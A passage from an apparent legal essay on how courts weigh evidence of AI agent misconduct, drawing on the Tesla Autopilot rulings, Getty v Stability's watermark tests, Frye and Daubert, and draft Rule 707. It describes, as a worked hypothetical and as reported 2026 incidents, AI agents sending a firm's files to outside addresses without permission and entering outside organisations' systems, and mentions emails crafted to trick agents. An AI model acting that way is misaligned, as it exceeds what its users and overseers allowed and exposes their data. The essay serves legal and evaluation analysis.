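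A week later, with the trial under way, Bloom partly reversed herself. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) accepted that courts relax the similarity requirement when a party offers other accidents only to show notice. She cited appeals decisions from several other regions and an Eleventh Circuit case that admitted other Jaguar owners' complaints about fuel leaks and smells. To show notice, the plaintiffs had to prove only that a substantially similar defect had caused the other collisions. She admitted the crashes in the NHTSA report that happened before McGee's, but only to show notice. The plaintiffs could also show the jury Tesla's answers mentioning the other accidents, but could not go into detail about them.

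Tesla told NHTSA in 2023 that the problem of inattentive drivers applied to every model with any version of Autopilot, which helped the plaintiffs. Bloom treated the statement as evidence that the earlier crashes had a defect in common, so the plaintiffs did not have to match the cars one by one. The statement came too late to show what Tesla knew in 2019. If a developer admitted that several versions of its model share a fault, a claimant with a long list of AI incidents could likewise avoid having to match the versions one by one.

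Bloom added in a footnote that the period of notice did not end when McGee bought his car. Tesla could update cars over the air, so it could have changed the driver monitoring at almost any time before the crash. Most AI agents are easier to update than a car, and a developer who runs the model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Complaints that arrive after a customer signs up but before the harm would therefore also count as notice.

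### What the investigators wrote

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates serious transport accidents and had reported on the Brown crash. Federal law bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil action for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". The plaintiffs argued that this covered only lawsuits about the accident the Board had investigated. Bloom read "matter" to include the suspected design defect, and excluded the Board's reports and safety recommendations entirely. The plaintiffs could still use the factual reports of individual NTSB investigators, and the statute did not bar them from using NHTSA's work.

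Congress wanted the Board to speak freely about how to prevent the next accident. If litigants could use the Board's conclusions, they would have a reason to try to influence them. This statute protects only the NTSB, so it would not cover a report on an AI incident by UK AISI or METR, but the same worry applies. A developer that expects an evaluator's conclusions to appear in a damages claim has a reason to restrict the evaluator's access or argue over the wording. The distinction between what an investigator recorded and what a board concluded is also useful for AI incidents, because the transcript of an agent's actions is usually firmer evidence than somebody's explanation of why it acted.

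### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensatory damages was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial, partly because of the other crashes. According to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (June 2026), Tesla has since appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

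Tesla argued that the Eleventh Circuit has no looser test for notice. It cited decisions that applied the ordinary test to what a defendant knew or could foresee, and said that Bloom had relied on rulings from other regions and on cases about which documents a party must hand over before trial. The argument has some merit, but the two sides are closer than they appear. The Eleventh Circuit's ordinary test already asks whether the incidents were alike enough for a jury to infer that the defendant could foresee this one, and it allows some flexibility depending on how the evidence is used. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a plaintiff must prove about each incident. If Tesla wins on this point, a claimant with a database of several hundred AI incidents would probably have to establish the system version and circumstances of each, even to show notice.

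Tesla's other complaint is harder to answer. Bloom told the jurors to consider the earlier crashes only as evidence that Tesla was aware of them, and not to infer that a defect had caused them. But the plaintiffs' lawyers could still argue for punitive damages because Tesla had ignored a string of similar accidents. Jurors who have heard that argument are unlikely to keep the crashes out of their thinking about whether Autopilot was defective, and the research that Anderson reviews gives little reason to trust instructions of this kind. Evidence of notice can also be admissible without being strong enough to justify punitive damages. As Tesla pointed out, a Florida appeals court had ruled in 2025 that the plaintiff in the Banner case could not seek them.

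### Experiments staged for a trial

American judges treat staged tests much as they treat evidence of other accidents. If a party presents an experiment as a re-creation of the event, the conditions must be substantially similar. If the party wants only to demonstrate a general property, such as the temperature at which a plastic softens, the conditions can differ more, as long as jurors will not mistake the demonstration for a re-enactment.

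A behavioural evaluation can be offered to show what an agent is capable of or what it probably did on a particular occasion. A tester can use almost any prompt to show that an agent is capable of uploading a file to an outside address. But a tester who says that the agent probably uploaded a firm's files on a particular night is making a claim about the conditions that night. The video or transcript looks the same in both cases, and a lawyer may offer it to show capability and then argue from it that the agent uploaded the files. Whether the testing method is reliable is a separate question under the Frye and Daubert tests.

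### Getty's watermarks

England has no rule called "substantial similarity", but in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025) a judge had to decide how far staged tests of a generative model proved what it did for ordinary users. The case concerned Stable Diffusion, a family of models that make pictures from written prompts. Its developers had trained it on images from the web, including some from the picture agency Getty Images, which watermarks the images on its website. Some of the pictures the model generated carried a distorted watermark from Getty or its iStock brand, and Getty sued Stability AI for trade mark infringement, among other claims.

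Both sides agreed that Getty had to prove that each version of the model had probably produced at least one watermarked picture in the United Kingdom. Getty had pictures from its own tests and pictures that strangers had posted online, but it could not show that any of the strangers were in the United Kingdom. It therefore had to use the model's general behaviour to argue that an unrecorded event had happened. Its task was much easier than the claimant's in the invented case, because any one picture out of a very large number would do, while the claimant must prove what happened on one night.

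The procedure is worth copying. In December 2024 each side served a notice of experiments, which set out its tests and the facts it meant to prove with them. Each side replied, and Stability served further experiments in March 2025. The two sides also agreed on a method for sampling 10,000 prompts written by real users. When Getty argued at the end of the trial that this sample was too small, Smith pointed out that Getty had accepted the method and had not proposed a larger sample. If the parties to an American case about an AI agent exchanged test scenarios early, each could object to the other's before anyone ran them, which would be cheaper than arguing about them in front of a jury.

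### "Wilful contrivance"

Stability's main argument was that watermarks appeared only through the "wilful contrivance" of the user, and it could point to much in Getty's tests to support this. A solicitor at Getty's law firm had given the model long captions copied from Getty's websites, captions that ChatGPT had reworded, prompts modelled on Getty's house style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", phrases she understood might produce watermarks. She accepted in cross-examination that her only interest was in getting watermarks, and that ugly or absurd pictures would not have deterred her.

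The experts largely agreed about what this proved. Thomas Brox, for Stability, compared the tests to an adversarial attack, in which researchers test whether they can push a model into a particular output. He regarded the tests as valid "proof of existence" and did not mean the comparison as a criticism. Hany Farid, Getty's expert, accepted that they could not measure how often ordinary users would see a watermark. The two agreed in a joint statement that Getty's prompts "likely over-estimate the general prevalence of watermarks".

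Stability had run its own tests, using 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a public collection of real users' prompts. It generated 4,000 pictures from each of four versions and found no watermarks. Brox agreed that this sample probably understated the rate, and both experts thought that the collection might lean towards artists. The sample was also too small to rule out a low rate. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a tester would more often than not find no watermarks in 4,000 pictures. Users of Stability's own web service had reportedly made roughly 170 million pictures by October 2022, and at that rate about 17,000 of them would have watermarks.

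Smith found that she could not determine the probability of a watermark from either side's experiments. She had two sets of tests that tended to support opposite conclusions, much like the 12 transfers in 400 runs and none in 1,000. She asked which of Getty's prompts resembled prompts that real people write, rather than averaging the results or choosing the expert who seemed better.

### Sorting the prompts

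Usage records showed that customers of Getty's own image generator sometimes paste in Getty's captions, with matches of five words or more in at least 15 per 10,000 prompts. Stability's sample of 10,000 prompts contained only one such match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. Getty's witness accepted that the two groups of users behaved differently. Smith therefore gave no weight to the watermarks that came from copied captions, or to those that came from reworded captions or imitations of Getty's style.

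Smith accepted that people used the two short phrases, "vector art" and "news photo", in prompts. Somebody had posted four pictures on Reddit in August 2022 from a prompt that included "vector art", and at least one carried an iStock watermark. The evidence for "news photo" was a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, generated by version 1.5, which was outside the case. Smith could use that picture to show that people type "news photo", but not to show how the disputed versions behaved. Getty's tests then showed how those versions responded to the phrase. This is a good model for a case about an AI agent, where usage records can establish that a situation occurs and tests can establish what the system does in it.

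Getty had collected 26 pictures from real use that carried its main watermark, but could name the exact model version for only six. Four of these came from real users of version 2.1, and the prompts Getty knew were plain ones, such as a request for a photo of two girls hugging. Another, of a musician with steam-powered instruments, came from the later SD XL model. It was made on 4 March 2023, more than a month before that model's public release, while Stability's engineers were working to remove watermarks from the training data. Smith held that it was evidence only about an unreleased model. She did accept pictures by users abroad as evidence about users in Britain, because nobody had suggested that the model worked differently there.

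### Findings version by version

| Version | Getty's tests | Evidence from real use | Finding for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | 16 to 22 watermarked pictures per version | Posted pictures, user complaints, internal emails | At least one user probably saw each brand's watermark |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 16 and 22 pictures, all with the Getty mark | Posted pictures from 2.1, user complaints | Proved for Getty, not for iStock |
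| SD XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts; four pictures in separate tests | None after release | Not proved for either brand |

Getty's case on the early versions was easier because Stability admitted that version 1 produced watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent and that version 2.1 could produce them without contrivance.

Getty asked the judge to infer that the later versions had inherited the fault, but Smith refused. Stability had taken steps to fix the problem, nobody had found a watermark in a picture from real use after release, and Brox thought the results pointed to better filtering of the training data. The four pictures from the separate tests came from copied or reworded captions, apart from one whose prompt contained Getty's name and so fell outside the case. Getty replied that people throw away pictures with watermarks and do not report them. That is a fair point about any software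 fault, but Getty could have sought the more than 243 million user-generated pictures that Stability held. It had agreed not to pursue them after Stability's lawyers objected to the cost, and the judge held that it could not now complain about the gap.

If a developer has tried to fix a fault between versions, finding it in the old version is weak evidence that the new version has it. Finding it in the new version is stronger evidence that the old version had it too, although retraining sometimes introduces new faults. A claimant who can only get access to the current version of an agent is therefore not always at a disadvantage.

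### OpenAI and the New York Times

When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it relied on outputs that reproduced its journalism. OpenAI raised a similar objection, that the Times had contrived the prompts to obtain them.

How much this objection matters depends on what the outputs are meant to prove. To show that a model has retained the text of an article, the Times can use a strange prompt almost as well as an ordinary one, unless the prompt itself supplied the text. But to show that readers use the model in place of a subscription, it needs evidence that readers write prompts of that kind. Under the approach in the Getty case, it would have little support for that claim if they don't.

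When an agent is tested, the fact that a prompt was contrived should count against it only if nobody in the agent's real setting would have had a reason to write something similar. Some of the people who deal with agents are hostile. An agent that reads incoming email, for example, may meet a message that an attacker has written to trick it into sending files out. A tester who writes such a message is contriving it just as the attacker would.

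### A checklist for AI agents

Bloom's eight questions convert fairly easily into questions about an agent. The car's year and model correspond to the model version, and differences between Autopilot systems correspond to differences in instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. Whether Autopilot was on becomes whether the agent was acting by itself or under a person's step-by-step direction. The type of collision and the alleged defect become the kind of act and the fault that supposedly caused it. The Getty case adds the prompts to the list, along with the need for evidence that real users write them.

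A product's name may not be enough to identify the system, since the developer can change the underlying model without changing the name. Parties should look for the exact version and the date of any update.

A single sentence telling the agent to ask before using outside services may change the result, so the tester needs the full text of the instructions the agent was given.

An agent's tools determine what it can attempt, and its permissions determine which attempts succeed. For example, an agent that cannot reach an outside server will never send a file there.

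*Safeguards* include filters, monitoring programs and human approval. A test with any of them off, such as UK AISI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, is a poor measure of what a customer would get with them on.

*Prompts* are everything the agent reads during the job, including the user's request, documents, error messages and the results of its own actions.

Few incidents will match on all of these. A difference counts against the evidence if it would probably change how often the agent does the thing in dispute, and a party who relies on a difference should be ready to test it. This is easier with agents than with cars, because a tester can change one sentence of an agent's instructions and repeat the runs overnight, whereas nobody could rerun the Brown crash with a different driver.

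### The missing files again

Suppose that the firm in the invented case has lost its activity logs but kept its configuration records. They allow this comparison:

| | The night in question | Claimant's 400 runs | Developer's 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | March release | March release | June release |
| Instructions | Finish the job; ask before using outside services | Finish the job | As on the night |
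| Tools | File copying, web upload | The same | The same |
| Permissions | Any outside address | Any outside address | Approved addresses only |
| Safeguards | Upload monitor off | Off | On |
| Prompts | A routine request | 100 routine requests; 300 in which the approved server refused the files | Routine requests |

Eleven of the 12 transfers came from the 300 runs in which the server refused the files, and one came from the 100 routine runs.

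If the claimant wants to prove that the agent sent the files that night, the missing instruction is a serious problem, and the claimant's tester should repeat the runs with it. The value of the 300 runs depends on the server's history. If it had never refused a file at this firm, a judge could treat the runs as contrived, like the copied captions. If maintenance records show that it failed every few weeks, the situation is realistic, and the next question is whether it failed that night. The 100 routine runs are the closest match, but the agent made a transfer in only one of them, and it is difficult to say what a rate of one in 100 proves about a single event.

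The 300 runs are more useful for the claim that the agent is defective. The developer sells the agent to many customers, and servers fail. A design that responds to a failure by sending customers' files elsewhere may be unreasonable even if it caused no harm at this firm. The claimant would still have to show that the defect caused the loss.

The developer's test runs do poorly on the same checklist. Its tester used a later version, with the upload monitor on and outside addresses blocked, so the agent could not have sent a file out even if it had tried. Unless the tester recorded attempts as well as completed transfers, the count of zero may be due only to the block. Testers also disagree about how realistic a test must be to predict ordinary behaviour.

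Tests that the parties ran after the night of the incident cannot show that the developer had notice beforehand. Suppose two other customers had complained in the spring that the agent had uploaded files without permission, but they were using different tools and an older version. Under Bloom's approach, those differences would probably not make the complaints inadmissible, as long as the alleged fault was the same and the claimant used the complaints only to show what the developer knew.

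### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of outside organisations. A claimant suing over a file transfer would want the jury to hear about this.

These incidents are weak evidence that an office agent sent files out on a particular night. They involved particular models in particular setups, and the agents working on security exercises had been given tasks that involved breaking into things. An agent with a routine file job has a different task and usually different tools. The phrase "an AI agent exceeded its authority" covers both, but only because it leaves out the details a judge would need to compare them. A claimant who offered a list of such incidents without those details would be in the same position as the *Benavides* plaintiffs with their 229 crashes.

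These incidents are much better evidence of notice. A developer whose own agents had gone beyond their permitted systems could hardly say that it had no reason to check whether its office agent respected limits. The argument is weaker against a different developer. The crashes in *Benavides* all involved Tesla's own cars, and a company does not automatically know what has gone wrong with a competitor's product. But the agent incidents were public, and a firm that sells or uses agents would have some trouble explaining why it had ignored them.

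Anthropic's investigation may matter more than the number of incidents. Anthropic identified "biased reasoning" as a problem that recurred across them. A claimant could use that finding to argue that incidents which looked different had a common cause, as the *Benavides* plaintiffs did with Tesla's 2023 filing. Anthropic could reply that the label covers different errors in different runs. The claimant would also have to check the dates of the incidents, though a finding made after the harm can still help to show that the earlier incidents are related.

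## Do AI evaluations pass the Frye and Daubert tests?

Even if a claimant's test runs resemble the disputed incident closely enough, the tester's testimony must still satisfy the rules on expert evidence. Jurors cannot easily judge whether 400 runs of an AI agent support a tester's conclusions, so American judges screen the tester's method first. Federal courts and most states use the Daubert test. A minority of states, including California, where many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are pending, keep some form of the older Frye test. A plain count of what an agent did in testing would probably pass either test. An opinion about what the agent is inclined to do is more likely to be excluded, mainly because the tester has to infer the inclination from the count.

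### The Frye test and the states that keep it

In 1922, lawyers defending James Frye on a murder charge in Washington, D.C., offered an expert who had measured his blood pressure to judge whether he was lying. The trial judge refused to let the expert testify, and in 1923 the appeals court agreed. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) quotes the appeals court's test, which requires the underlying principle to be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field". The lie detector failed this test because physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted it.

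Federal courts abandoned Frye in 1993 and most states have followed, including Florida, Maryland and New Jersey since 2018. California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington are the main states that keep a version of it. In New York, once a method is generally accepted, the judge still asks whether the tester followed it properly in that case. Minnesota also requires a separate showing that the particular test was reliable.

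One of California's two rules comes from *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about identifying speakers from voiceprints, and governs new scientific techniques. A party offering evidence from such a technique must show that the relevant scientists generally accept it, that the witness is qualified, and that the tester used correct procedures in the case at hand.

Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges must exclude any expert opinion that rests on unsuitable material, does not follow from its material, or is speculative. A small maker of dental implants had sued over a failed clinical trial, and its expert projected lost profits that could exceed $1 billion by comparing the company with the leaders of its industry. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the projection. An expert who measured how often one AI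 agent leaks files, and assumed the same rate for another agent because the same developer made both, would face a similar objection.

### Frye applied to the 400 runs

Frye courts screen only novel scientific evidence, so the developer in the invented case would have to persuade the judge that the evaluation is a novel method. If the claimant's tester reports only that the agent made 12 unauthorised file transfers in 400 runs, the evidence resembles a mechanic's report that an engine stalled on 12 of 400 starts, and a count like that doesn't need scientific consensus behind it. The developer would reply that the tester also wrote the scenarios, and that choosing situations to bring out a trait is what psychologists do when they design a personality test. This reply is stronger if the tester goes beyond the count and says the agent is inclined to send files out, because that is a scientific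 conclusion about the agent.

A judge who treats the evaluation as novel science must decide whose acceptance counts. The relevant community could include machine-learning researchers in general, the smaller group who build evaluations, software testers, and specialists in psychological measurement, whose statistics Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapt. Professional evaluators presumably accept evaluation as a method, but measurement specialists would probably question more closely whether a scenario measures what its name suggests.

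*State v. Puloka*, a Washington case about AI-enhanced video, suggests how a court might choose the relevant scientific community. The judge looked to forensic video analysts rather than the film-makers who commonly use such software, and found that the analysts did not generally accept it. For AI evaluations, the equivalent community would be people who use them to work out what an AI system did in a particular incident. Few people do that work, and they have had little time to agree on how to do it.

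Courts are also wary when the only people who accept a method have a stake in it. In *Kelly*, the prosecution's main witness on voiceprints was a police officer who had built his career on them, and the court doubted that he could fairly describe the opposing views. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *People v. Williams* (2020), about DNA software that the New York City medical examiner's office had developed and controlled. It ruled that the trial judge should have held a Frye hearing, because approval from the developer's own circle was no substitute for independent review. AI developers carry out a large share of the evaluations of their own models, so agreement among their staff would not count for much, while agreement among academic researchers and government testers such as UK AISI would count for more.

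The hardest question is what the field must accept. Scientists in 1923 accepted that a cuff could measure blood pressure, but the court excluded the expert's testimony because they had not accepted the inference from blood pressure to lying. On that reading, researchers must accept both the method of running a scenario many times and reporting a rate, and the inference from that rate to an inclination.

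In *Grady v. Frito-Lay* (2003), a man blamed a Doritos chip for tearing his oesophagus, and his expert had measured the force needed to break the chips. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to show that scientists accepted this method as a way of reaching the expert's conclusion that the chips stayed too hard and sharp to swallow safely, and that they had not shown this. An opponent of an AI evaluation could similarly argue that scientists accept scenario testing as a way to find faults but not as a way to establish what a system will do in actual use.

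A good counter-argument is that Frye courts commonly say they review methods and leave conclusions to cross-examination, and a judge could treat "inclined" as a loose way of stating the rate. But if the tester means more than the rate, the published research supports the objection. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise single propensity scores, and it is difficult to argue that the field has accepted a method for computing a propensity while researchers still dispute how to do it.

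Scenarios that the claimant's tester wrote for the lawsuit raise a smaller problem, because nobody outside the lawsuit has had a chance to accept them. Most courts would not require such acceptance, just as they do not require scientists to approve each blood sample. But under *Kelly* the tester must show that the new scenarios follow accepted procedure, and at present it would be difficult to say what that procedure is.

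### Daubert, *Joiner*, *Kumho Tire* and Rule 702

The families in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's limb defects. Lower courts had rejected their experts because the field did not generally accept the experts' methods. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced Frye, and it made the trial judge responsible for deciding whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and whether it fits the facts. Singh and Devi list the factors that the Court suggested:

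- whether anyone can test the method
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- standards that control how people use the method
- acceptance in the relevant scientific community.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) later shaped the Daubert test. An electrician with lung cancer relied on experts who cited studies of infant mice given massive doses of industrial chemicals. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges could reach opposite decisions about the same AI evaluation and an appeals court could uphold both.

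In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a tyre expert had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and concluded that a defect caused the blowout. The Court extended the judge's duty to technical and experience-based experts and told judges to apply the Daubert factors flexibly. An expert in court must be as rigorous as experts in the field are in their ordinary work. This would matter for a security engineer who tests AI agents by attacking them and has never published a paper. The judge could ask whether the engineer would rely on the same 400 runs to advise an employer on whether to release the agent.

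Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the test. As National Law Review summarises it, expert evidence must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them to the facts of the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury.

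This amendment affects both sides in the invented case. The developer's tester ran the agent 1,000 times with outside addresses blocked and wants to say that the agent does not send files out. A judge who follows the amended rule cannot rely on cross-examination alone to expose the block. The judge must decide whether those runs are sufficient data for that opinion, and they almost certainly are not. The same rule lets a judge admit the claimant's count but bar the claimant's tester from telling jurors that the agent probably took the files.

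### The Daubert factors one by one

*Testing.* It is easy to test the claim that an agent sends files elsewhere in about 4 per cent of runs when the approved server refuses them. Another tester can repeat the 300 runs on the same version, and a very different rate would discredit the claim. The claim that "the agent is untrustworthy" is much harder to test, because it is unclear what result would refute it. Testing a prediction also means comparing it with what systems do outside the laboratory, and a judge will probably notice if a party has not done so.

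An evaluation's error rate is how often it gives the wrong result about the agent. The 3 per cent of runs with a transfer is a different figure, which measures the agent's behaviour. A program that checks whether a file left the network will rarely be wrong, but a model that grades conversations for honesty will sometimes mark honest answers as dishonest and dishonest ones as honest.

When the behaviour is rare, these mistakes can account for much of the measured rate. Let *q* be the share of runs that the grader marks as bad, *s* the share of truly bad runs that it catches, and *c* the share of good runs that it correctly passes. The true rate is then (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1). Suppose a grader marks 12 of 400 runs as dishonest, catches 90 per cent of the truly dishonest runs and correctly passes 98 per cent of the honest ones. The formula gives 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1 per cent,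 which is four or five runs rather than 12. A grader that seems highly accurate can therefore more than double the apparent rate. The tester can correct for this only by knowing *s* and *c* fairly precisely. Petrova and Burden used 50 human-checked conversations, which at an error rate of 2 per cent would contain one mistake on average, too few to estimate that rate precisely.

Sampling adds a separate uncertainty. With 12 transfers in 400 runs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the transfer rate is about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. That interval applies only to the tester's mix of scenarios and does not address the larger worry that those scenarios were a poor match for the firm's office.

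*Peer review.* Much evaluation research appears as preprints (papers posted before outside review) or in developers' own reports, and a test that one side builds for a lawsuit has normally had no review. The Court in *Daubert* treated publication as relevant but not essential, so a lack of peer review would rarely decide admissibility alone. Still, a tester who adapts a published set of scenarios is in a better position than one who writes new ones.

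General acceptance still counts under Daubert, but as one factor among several. A judge who finds the field divided over propensity scores could still admit a careful count with a low error rate. Almost every evaluation is weak on another factor, the standards that control how a test is run.

*Fit.* In *Daubert* the Court illustrated fit with the phases of the moon. Knowing them can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether a person was unusually likely to behave irrationally that night, unless there is scientific support for the link. Similarly, an AI evaluation can be scientifically sound and still have no bearing on the disputed fact. Fit therefore overlaps with substantial similarity. If the server was working on the night in question, the 300 runs in which the server refused the files would fail both requirements as proof of what the agent did.

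### Counts, scores, profiles and indicators

*A plain count of outputs* is the easiest to admit. A technician who watched the runs could arguably testify about them as an ordinary witness, but the lawyer will normally need an expert to explain how the scenarios were chosen and why the rate matters. The tester should keep the transcripts and report each kind of scenario separately, since the pooled 3 per cent combines a rate of 3.7 per cent when the server refused the files with 1 per cent on routine requests. In a Frye state, the test may not apply to the count.

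A model-graded score depends on a second AI system, so the expert for the party offering it must also show that the grader is reliable for this kind of conversation. Petrova and Burden's check would help support a claim that one model did better overall than another, because the grader's scores tracked the human scores closely. It would help much less with a claim that a particular answer was manipulative, because the grader and the human raters hardly agreed on which failings a conversation contained.

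Their study is open to an obvious line of cross-examination, because Anthropic made both the grader and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model with the highest pass rate. This does not show that the grader was biased, and the human ratings are some evidence against bias, but an expert should be ready to show that a grader from another developer gives similar results. A lawyer could also have people regrade every run that matters, which is practical when there are only 12.

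*A behavioural profile* will be harder to admit because it combines several judgements: that the scenarios measure a trait, that the trait is stable across situations, and that the trait's name describes what the scenarios measured. Petrova and Burden's finding that good results tend to go together supports the idea of a general tendency across models, but it does not show that a poor overall score predicts a particular act. An expert who reasoned from a low "honesty" score to one night's file transfer would leave the kind of gap between data and opinion that the Supreme Court found too wide in *Joiner*. California has been less strict about profiles of people, admitting a psychologist's opinion based on standard personality tests without *Kelly* review, but those tests had been used for decades.

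*An expert indicator* is the hardest to classify because the sign and its interpretation are separate pieces of evidence. If the agent writes in its log that it will use an outside server because the approved one is down, jurors can read that themselves. An expert's testimony that the passage shows a disposition to ignore limits is harder to classify, because researchers still disagree about how faithfully a model's recorded reasoning reflects the process that produced its action.

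An expert may rely on experience under Rule 702, but the committee note that Furman quotes requires such a witness to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. An expert on model reasoning could do this by labelling a large set of transcripts without knowing what the agent went on to do, and showing that the labels predict its actions. Evidence based on patterns inside a model would face a stricter version of this requirement, because finding the patterns requires a new technique. *Frye* and *Kelly* were designed for evidence of this kind, and jurors may give it too much credit because it looks like a scan of the machine's mind.

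### Technical standards in 2026

A DNA laboratory works under accreditation and written protocols, so a lawyer can ask its analyst whether she departed from them. AI evaluators have far fewer such requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which advises organisations to measure the risks of their systems but doesn't prescribe a test for any particular behaviour. In early 2026 NIST also published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. This is closer to what a court would want, but it is a draft on good practice that testers are not required to follow.

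The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and a technical specification on measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform, ISO/IEC TS 4213. A company can meet the management standard and still run a poor evaluation. The specification might help an expert report a grader's errors, since a grader is a classifier, but following it would not establish that the graded behaviour amounts to a propensity.

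Among the AI safety institutes, UK AISI has probably done the most to create a common practice. It publishes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, which other testers use. Shared software makes it easier to repeat someone else's test and find mistakes in it, but each tester still chooses which scenarios to use.

These documents and tools would help a party show that it ran its evaluation carefully, which counts under Daubert's standards factor. They do not establish general acceptance under Frye of any inference from a test rate to a propensity. Government institutes have also stated the limits of such tests explicitly, which makes it awkward to cite their work as proof that the field accepts such an inference.

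### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so if a tester testifies and relies on a model's scores, the judge examines those scores under that rule. It is less clear which standard applies when a party offers the scores without an expert, perhaps as a printout from an employee who ran the test. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), such AI output usually only has to be relevant and authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims it is.

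The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. National Law Review reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft. The Department of Justice dissented because it thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A trial lawyers' group feared that it would cover location data and surveillance footage, and others worried that the cost of technical experts would favour the richer side.

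The committee rewrote the draft at its meeting on 7 May 2026. According to Furman, the committee's chair, the new version covers products of "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided not to publish this version until technology experts had reviewed it. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting, left the rule for revision and further study.

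The revised draft rule would apply to a model-graded evaluation if a party offered the scores alone. A grader's verdict that an answer was deceptive is a product of AI, and a human who gave the same verdict after reviewing hundreds of conversations would normally be an expert. If the tester testified, Rule 702 would apply instead. The two rules' requirements are nearly the same, so the draft rule would mainly stop a party from using a developer's published table of scores to avoid having anyone defend the grading.

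The outputs of the agent under test are also products of AI, but the claimant offers them as things the agent did, as one might offer a video of a machine malfunctioning. Rule 702 would not normally apply to a witness's report that the agent uploaded a file, because the witness would be describing an event. The draft rule follows Rule 702, so it would not normally apply to the agent's outputs. It probably would not cover a simple program that counts uploads either, because the program makes no expert judgement. The question is harder when a party asks the agent to explain its conduct and offers the explanation as proof of the agent's motive. A judge should apply the rule to that explanation, because it is an AI system's opinion about an AI system.

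The draft committee note contains the closest thing to a checklist for AI evaluations that the federal courts have produced. A judge would consider whether the inputs were sufficient, whether someone had validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand", what records the system keeps, whether independent bodies had evaluated it, and whether the opposing party had enough information about how it works. For a grading model, this would mean keeping the exact version and its instructions, because a developer may withdraw or change a commercial model before trial. Under the note, judges would usually exclude evidence from a system whose results nobody can explain, unless an expert can show a low error rate through validation studies. Large language models nearly fit that description, so the parties would mostly argue about validation.

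The committee heard from its experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. This difficulty affects evaluations because one test may use a simple script to count file transfers, a statistical package to compute the rate and a language model to judge the agent's explanations. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project of AI rules. Ontario may have rules sooner, as Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have rule text in November.

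Rule 707 is still a draft and has no legal force. An American judge can still use the questions in its note when a tester testifies, because Rule 702 already requires the judge to find the tester's methods reliable.

### The chatbot suits

A first ruling on an AI evaluation is most likely to come in a lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In the best-known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's answer, which attributes the harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things.

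The governing test varies from court to court, and the cases against OpenAI are spread across several states. *Raine* began in San Francisco's state court, which ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists several included cases that began in Los Angeles. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count nine state courts, including Florida's, that will consider many of the same claims.

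| Court | Suits against OpenAI | Rule on expert evidence |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Superior Court | *Raine*, the coordinated cases and four suits filed in October 2026 | *Kelly* for new techniques; *Sargon* for all expert opinion |
| Federal court, Northern District of California | The Soelberg estate's suit; a class action over children's data | Rule 702 and Daubert |
| Federal court in Florida | Three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University | Rule 702 and Daubert |
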